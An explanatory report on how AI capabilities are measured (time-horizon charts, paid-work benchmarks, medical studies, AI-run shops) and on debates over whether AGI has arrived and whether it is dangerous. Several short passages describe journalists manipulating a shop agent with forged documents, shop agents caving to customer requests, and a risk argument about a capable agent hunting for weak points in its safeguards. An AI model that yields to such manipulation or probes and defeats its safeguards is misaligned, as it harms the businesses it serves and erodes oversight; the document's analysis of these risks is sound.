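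METR says its chart is not a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it as one. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Time horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across paid work.

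### Tasks that AI researchers delegate

AI companies can see how agents do on their own employees' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research staff were running agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. Success on delegated tasks generally rose between January and July. But a researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

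In November, OpenAI published figures on AI agents' work without human help. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most for this work, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

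In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates a 33-fold gap at 80% success for OpenAI's data and a 41-fold gap for Google's. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. But he compares the companies' data with horizons estimated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not with METR's measurements. For the best model in September, this method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is almost certainly too high. METR's best figure for public models in November was about the same at 50% success, and a model's horizon has to be shorter at 80% than at 50%.

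Part of the remaining gap comes from whose hours are counted, since METR times people who are new to the project. In its original experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task they put at two hours might count as ten hours on METR's scale. Researchers may also ask for things nobody could deliver, while METR mostly uses tasks that somebody has completed. Even with those allowances, the company data favour Naam's main point that a horizon measured on clean tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone on a messy one.

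### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two tests of paid work gave nearly opposite results in the autumn of 2025. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their work, such as a legal brief or a sales forecast. Other professionals compared AI and human work on each task without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's output as good as or better than the human's about 48% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

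The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work, or at least 25 hours each on average. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) both give 16.1%, and Import AI dates the result to July.

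Part of that sixfold increase came from a better harness rather than from the models themselves. The newer models had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The result is still real, since a customer could use these tools too.

The two tests give different results partly because they require different products. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce well. A freelance animator has to deliver a video in which the pictures match the voiceover. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish, and the client would have rejected the design. A grader may prefer one report to another and still think neither is ready to send.

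GDPval also gives detailed instructions. When OpenAI cut them to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out for itself what the task was about and what mattered. Even the freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but would not conclude from high scores that it can do a whole profession's work.

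The freelance projects also give direct evidence that the time a task takes people is not a general measure of how hard it is for AI systems. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken and found that the models did no worse on longer ones. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game.

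Scoring this kind of work automatically is nearly as hard as doing it. The Center built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and set its threshold so that it agreed with human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't operate the design software well won't detect that mismatch. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a company could use it to choose between them, but not to decide whether the chosen model can work unsupervised.

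The newest models have the same difficulty with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the tested models include some of the strongest available, so old data alone doesn't explain the gap.

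AI systems that fail to meet an employee's standard can still make useful progress across many smaller tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that performance improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few. This suggests that AI is more likely to take over parts of many jobs gradually than to replace one occupation all at once.

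### Code that works and code that people accept

Programming shows most clearly how much the scoring method can change the result. METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which the maintainers had completed in 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without further work. Code can do what was asked and still lack documentation, lack its own tests, or be hard for other programmers to follow.

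FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the highest in its comparison. The two tests use different tasks, and both companies sell coding tools. But the rise from none in 15 to nearly half suggests that agents have improved at the parts of programming that automatic tests miss, though a maintainer would still have to find and reject about half of the changes.

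### People working with AI

Most AI use involves a person who decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. The sample was small, and the developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects so well, but the result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

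In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. A new problem was that many developers declined to take part, or kept some tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI would have helped most on the missing tasks, as METR thought likely, the trial understated its benefit.

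METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning which model they use. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it measured the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, not the gain from using AI instead of working unaided. Still, the models came out only a few months apart, so the 2025 slowdown probably doesn't reflect what developers gain from AI today.

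*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a more worrying result, from a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

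When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Some participants gave the model too little information, as real patients do. Others didn't pick the correct suggestion from the several they received. Exam questions and conversations with simulated patients didn't predict these problems, so a developer relying on either would have expected the chatbots to help. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show that they do.

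Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a much better result for its MAI-DxO system in October. The AI and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

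This test is harder than an exam because the system has to decide what information to ask for. But the case file provides the facts it asks for, while a frightened patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore the advice. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together, they could give a hospital good reason to offer such a system to doctors, who know what to tell it, before offering it to patients at home.

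### Shops run by AI

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It found unusual products when customers asked for them. But it sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

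By December 2025, Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models, given it proper records of costs and customers, and opened branches in New York and London. The shop now rarely had a week in which it sold at a loss. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because that agent also tended to approve generous treatment of customers.

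The agents were still easy to talk into things. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion delivery until someone pointed out that American law bans trade in onion futures. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away its stock and used forged company documents to overrule its chief executive, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Neither shop was a controlled experiment, and customers who try to trick the manager do more damage than ordinary ones, but any business that takes orders from the public will have some customers who try.

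### What still makes a task hard

How easily someone can check a task's result is a better guide to where agents fail than how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of attempts. This is harder to do for choosing a research project, because the value of the choice may take years to become clear.

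METR's November tests included work of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while the best designs a year earlier were clearly below it. The same staff set the bar and graded the designs, so the exact ratings deserve less weight than the direction of change.

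Unclear instructions cause problems even when a model has the technical skill to do the task. In a June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw it solve software tasks that no public model had solved before, yet sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An employee who is unsure what the boss wants can ask or recall what the boss wanted last time, but an agent that doesn't notice the ambiguity will do neither, and may spend a week doing competent work on the wrong problem.

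Some of the weaknesses that sceptics cited in 2025 have largely gone. Agents can now finish self-contained software tasks that take a person several days, and their code is often good enough for a maintainer to accept. The shop's later record suggests that better tools and fixed procedures can prevent many simple commercial mistakes. Agents remain least reliable when the brief leaves out something important, when the other party is confused or dishonest, or when only an expert can tell finished work from work that just looks finished. Any estimate of what an agent saves on such tasks should include the cost of a person to supervise it.

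## Do today's systems already have general intelligence?

In 2023 the best language models still invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that later generations would nevertheless recognise them as the first examples of AGI. They compared the models to the 1945 computer ENIAC, which engineers could program for all kinds of calculation, unlike its predecessors. Today's computers are much faster and more reliable than ENIAC, but they are no more general.

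Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input the models could handle, and especially on the models' ability to pick up a new task from a prompt. If a user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some, a model that answers "love" and "hate" is doing a task its designers never planned for.

Their claim covers tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results someone can measure. That excludes cooking and also much office work, where the hard part is deciding what a good result would be. The comparison with ENIAC also makes the models look better than it should, because engineers can prove from a computer's design that it is general-purpose, but they can find out what a language model can do only by trying it. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the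 test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The 2023 argument therefore made a much stronger case for the models' breadth than for their competence.

### The case in *Nature*

By February 2026 the models were much better, and *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made a fuller case in *Nature*. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

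They then rule out four requirements that nobody applies to people. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since few people know even their own field perfectly, or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. A system also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does or surpass people, which would be superintelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they use:

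- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we ask of any person before calling them intelligent. The case for the expert tier is strong in mathematics but weaker in practical reasoning, given how easily customers talked the AI shopkeepers into bad deals. The top tier no longer looks remote. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that this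 internal model is more capable than Astra, so the result doesn't count as Astra's own.

Their best argument is about consistency. We never look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. We judge by what they say and do, often on much less evidence than language models have now supplied. Chen and colleagues use the same approach against particular objections:

- Models wait for instructions. So did the Oracle of Delphi, and a source that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.
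- Models have no bodies. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- Models need far more data than a child does. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.
- Models make things up. People also have false memories and state them with confidence.

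Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies conflicts with their own definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that they define it by what humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to count human tasks that involve movement. They could avoid this conflict by limiting the definition to tasks done in words and symbols, but that choice would largely decide in advance whether today's systems qualify.

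### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that we cannot infer intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table could answer anything someone typed, and no one would call it intelligent. He adds that shoppers can tell real fruit at a glance, but would look harder if they knew that many people were making convincing fakes. We likewise know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so we have reason to want better evidence of intelligence from them than from a person.

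Maudlin is right about the evidence, but better evidence now exists. A table can only return answers that someone has stored in it, so looking up answers can't explain how AI systems produced proofs that nobody had found before, or how Astra succeeded in the private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that Astra developed its own algebraic shorthand for the games and built tools while playing. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

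In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers know that the models work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without supposing any intelligence. On this view, evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. But no physical system could meet that condition. If neuroscientists fully explain the brain, people will still be intelligent. "Token prediction" also describes what pretraining rewards, and explains little about why a model gets one hard question right and another wrong.

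Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already given a general answer to objections like these. They distinguish prescriptive criticism, the claim that a system must have a certain design to count as intelligent, from empirical criticism, the prediction that a system with the wrong design will fail. They reject prescriptive criticism, arguing that if a system that isn't intelligent passes a test, someone should write a better test.

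### Performance and the original standard

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more empirical reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands their March 2026 letter in *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They argue that even impressive success at tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same output.

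In one of their examples, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain. An agreement score alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone relying on the ratings. Chen and colleagues' point that people also misremember things doesn't address the difference, because, as another commenter on Daily Nous remarks, a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky. Still, the experiment found the difference by observing behaviour, so it is more a reason to improve tests than to give up on them.

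Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models have no lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, need people to frame and check their work, and prove theorems mainly by recombining known techniques. The criticism about long tasks has become outdated fastest, since the best public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person more than a day. Recombining known techniques seems less like a limitation after the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and human mathematicians do a great deal of it too. The need for people to frame and check the work still fits the evidence from workplaces. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on adoption as well as ability, and firms can take years to reorganise around technology that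 already works.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that people who announce AGI have redefined it. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economic usefulness. But when Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, he meant a machine that could replace people at work, which is close to an economic definition. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores an agent only by the reward it collects, regardless of how it works inside. The formula supports their demand for a wide range of environments, but not their view that the underlying process matters.

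A different objection is that "human-level intelligence" doesn't name one thing. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls it "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, calling the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. That is too strong, because testers can measure how many of a stated set of tasks a system can do. The grab-bag objection is stronger against the phrase "human-level", because current systems are far ahead of people on some abilities and behind on others. It would no longer apply if a system matched people on all of them.

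Much of this argument would continue even if everyone agreed about every test result, because the two sides would still differ over whether intelligence requires goals of its own, a body, humanlike inner workings or efficient learning. Chollet's definition, for example, ranks a chess master who needed one year to reach that level above one who needed ten. No experiment could show that Chollet's definition, or that of Chen and colleagues, gives the wrong meaning of the word. Experiments can still show whether models can identify when they are likely to be wrong, whether they retain what they learn from one week to the next, and how much worse they perform when nobody has prepared the task for them.

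### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman had once expected a single big moment but now said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Brockman also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, reaching AGI would have had contractual consequences.

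Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported.

The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Several of those tests have never been run on Astra, and the society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. Brockman had stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer, but Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are strong results for a machine, but a new employee who failed that often on routine office software would need a lot of supervision.

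Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was very confident Astra could be caught failing at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He is probably right, but Chen and colleagues would reply that generality doesn't require success at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney makes a more useful objection to another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

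Hanna and Bender (2025) had argued a year earlier, in *The Myth of AGI*, that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. Nvidia sells the chips these systems run on, and OpenAI sells the systems. But a speaker's motive doesn't make a claim false, and the *Nature* comment, which came from a university, reached a similar conclusion.

### The Marcus–Brundage test

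Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had co-written the reply to Chen and colleagues, answered Huang within hours and pointed to a test that he had agreed in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks at three levels:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours
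- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- The most accomplished people: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, with roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the last task to 20 papers that rely on results already in computer-readable libraries, and the AI must succeed on all 20.

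There is no official score yet. Public evidence gives Astra a good claim to two tasks, learning new games and translating proofs, though ARC-AGI-3's small grid games are simpler than most video games, and a panel would want more than the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof might also earn a third point, for discovery, if it holds up and the judges both accept mathematics and credit the internal model that produced it. Reliable bug-free code still looks beyond current systems, since maintainers would reject about half of the best model's changes on FrontierCode 2.0. An unofficial count is therefore two or three out of ten, and most of the other tasks have had too little public testing to judge. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025.

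A low score is weak evidence against general intelligence. To pass, a system must do eight of the ten tasks. Only six are at the ordinary or expert level, so it must also do at least two of the four hardest, which hardly any person could do. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that fewer would be evidence of its absence.

### Who moved the goalposts?

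*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says that he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then shifted the debate to ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge in that form, because the bet that set out those tasks is ten months older than the definition and nearly two years older than Astra.

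Marcus did make his test harder earlier, though. In a challenge to Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) required success on three of five benchmarks. Four of those five, covering films, novels, code and proofs, reappear in the bet with Brundage. A system that mastered films, novels and proofs would have passed the 2022 test but would need five more successes to pass the later one.

Companies and consultants, by contrast, have lowered the standard for general intelligence. Musser observes that people in the AI field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance to keep the two apart, while the leading laboratories now try to erase it. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. But a system can qualify for Forrester's lowest grade of AGI by working only within a specific domain and under close supervision, and many researchers would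 call that narrow AI. Even so, Forrester found that Astra barely passed the threshold on two of its three criteria, learning and tool-building, and was weak on collaboration.

### One system, nine verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence depends heavily on which of the main definitions is used. It most clearly fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires full marks, including for storing new memories. Forrester notes that Astra loses what it learns when a run ends.

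Today's systems also fall short of the standard in OpenAI's own charter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, which ran a different model, completed only about 16% of freelance projects. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

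| Definition or test | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | It can attempt almost any information task that a user describes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Expert-level results in several fields, though practical reasoning is less secure |
| Forrester | Yes, barely | It learns within a session and builds its own tools |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score, and the definition sets no pass mark |
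| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | It learned new games efficiently, but games are a small part of human skill |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | Not shown | No one has compared it with skilled adults across an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It doesn't store new memories between sessions |
| OpenAI's charter | No, on present evidence | Agents still fail at most complete freelance projects |
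| Marcus and Brundage | Not yet | Two or three tasks of the eight required, by an unofficial count |

Some people conclude from such disagreements that AGI was never real. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that a destination can be real even if it is vague up close. A comment on *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post arguing that the models of that month were "minimum viable AGI", gives the example of asking "Which way is my house?", which is a sensible question from across the city but has no useful answer in the front yard. Another commenter borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say exactly when they entered it but still need to rope themselves together at some point.

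These comparisons show that a thing can exist even if its boundary is blurred. They fit the definitions in the table less well, because they assume a single house or a single cloud. Some of the definitions have fairly sharp boundaries, but in different places, and Astra has crossed some but not others. A claim that AGI has arrived is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

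## Does general intelligence make an AI system dangerous?

Some people find the arrival of AGI reassuring, others find it alarming, and a third group feels safe because they think it hasn't arrived. All of them treat generality as evidence about danger. Listing the steps in their arguments makes the missing premises easier to see.

### "AGI is here, and nothing terrible happened"

- AI systems now have general intelligence.
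- No catastrophe has followed.
- So the people who feared general AI were mistaken.

Sam Altman has come close to stating both premises. Windows Central reports that he suggested on a podcast that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world that much. Like Sloan, he is untroubled by AGI's arrival but did not conclude that the technology is safe.

*The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) argues that fears about AI are mistaken because the harms predicted earlier did not occur. Messer, a technology entrepreneur, recalls forecasts that AI would eliminate jobs in trucking, radiology and translation, and points out that American unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026. According to Messer, when the jobs didn't disappear, the same forecasters switched in late 2023 to warning about superintelligence and extinction.

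The unemployment figures are good evidence against forecasts of rapid mass job loss, but very weak evidence about extinction. Messer's history is wrong. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a 2014 warning from Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers about whether people could control advanced AI at all, and a 1965 description by the computer scientist I.J. Good of machines that design ever better machines.

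David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a more precise version of the argument in August 2025. In the text reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he says that "Doomer narratives" predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. This counts against the prediction of a single runaway model, but it has no bearing on harm from several competing models or from people who misuse them. Sacks also acknowledged that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

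The missing premise is that if general AI were dangerous, a catastrophe would have happened by now. How plausible that is depends on how high the forecast risk was. Suppose someone gives equal odds to the view that general AI is harmless and the view that it has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability of the second view should fall from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose the second view puts the risk at 20% a year, which would be intolerable in any other industry. Even if that view were correct, three years would pass without a catastrophe about half the time (0.8³, or 51%), so its probability should fall only from 50% to 34%.

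How much evidence the quiet record provides also depends on when AGI arrived. If it arrived with GPT-3 in 2020, as Sloan believes, the record is six years long, but for most of that time the systems were too weak to do much damage on their own. If it arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the record covers only three months. Companies were also limiting what models could reach and refusing some requests, so the quiet record is not evidence that these safeguards are unnecessary.

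### "AI is not general yet, so serious risk is far off"

- Only a system with general intelligence could do very serious harm.
- Today's systems are not general and will not be for a long time.
- So very serious harm is far off, and there is time to prepare.

Brookings argued in July 2025 that AI companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence, and concluded that there was still plenty of time to work on the problem.

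Later events have weakened some of the evidence. Brookings saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on agents. Even if general AI were twenty years away, we could not conclude that there is "plenty of time", because nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve.

The first premise is even weaker. Brookings argues that narrow systems can have dire consequences when they go wrong, but only within particular domains. Some of those domains are very large. In 2017 WannaCry, a program that used no AI, copied itself between computers and locked their files, forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a program for designing medicines could propose thousands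 of highly toxic molecules within hours. The program's narrowness did not prevent this, although someone would still have had to make and use the molecules to harm anyone.

Gary Marcus doubts that AI is generally intelligent but does not conclude that it is safe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI could end the human species by 2030 but accepts that it poses many real risks. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that governments have begun to use unreliable AI in war, which could lead to thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths. Those deaths would happen because users overestimated what the system could do.

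*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues instead that talk of existential risk mainly distracts from surveillance by technology companies and the concentration of computing power. It calls the existential-risk thesis "a speculative hypothesis" rather than a demonstrated probability. Both points may be fair. Concentrated power is itself a serious harm, with or without AGI, but a speculative hypothesis can still be too likely to ignore.

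### "AI is general, so it is dangerous"

- AI systems now have general intelligence.
- So they are dangerous.

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post about "minimum viable AGI", comes closest to saying that general intelligence makes an AI system dangerous. It says that the models of that month can do novel reasoning, plan, and pursue goals, including intermediate goals they set themselves, and that they are flexible enough to attempt most human tasks. It also warns that we are "nowhere near ready". In the comments, its author says that calling the models AGI might prompt people to act to reduce existential risk.

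A system that can do nearly anything can presumably do some harmful things, but breadth doesn't guarantee the particular abilities that a given harm requires. As with the flight-booking agent, harm also depends on the system's propensities and access. It depends, too, on whether a person directs the system to do harm and whether safeguards stop it. The more people use the system, the more often a rare failure will occur.

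If an agent performs 100 million tasks a day, attempts something harmful in one of every million tasks, and gets past its safeguards in one of every hundred such attempts, it will cause one harmful incident a day on average. In a laboratory that runs the same agent on a thousand tasks a day, an incident would happen about once every 270 years. A very broad model that one person uses for help with crosswords, on a computer with no network connection, will probably never harm anyone.

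This calculation assumes that the agent's attempts hit the safeguards at random. A capable agent may instead look for a weak point, and once it finds one, it can use it again. A reasonable version of the alarmed argument is therefore that enough ability eventually defeats limits on access, but this argument is incomplete without a reason to expect that a capable system would try to defeat them.

### Bostrom's two theses

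The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument on this question in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

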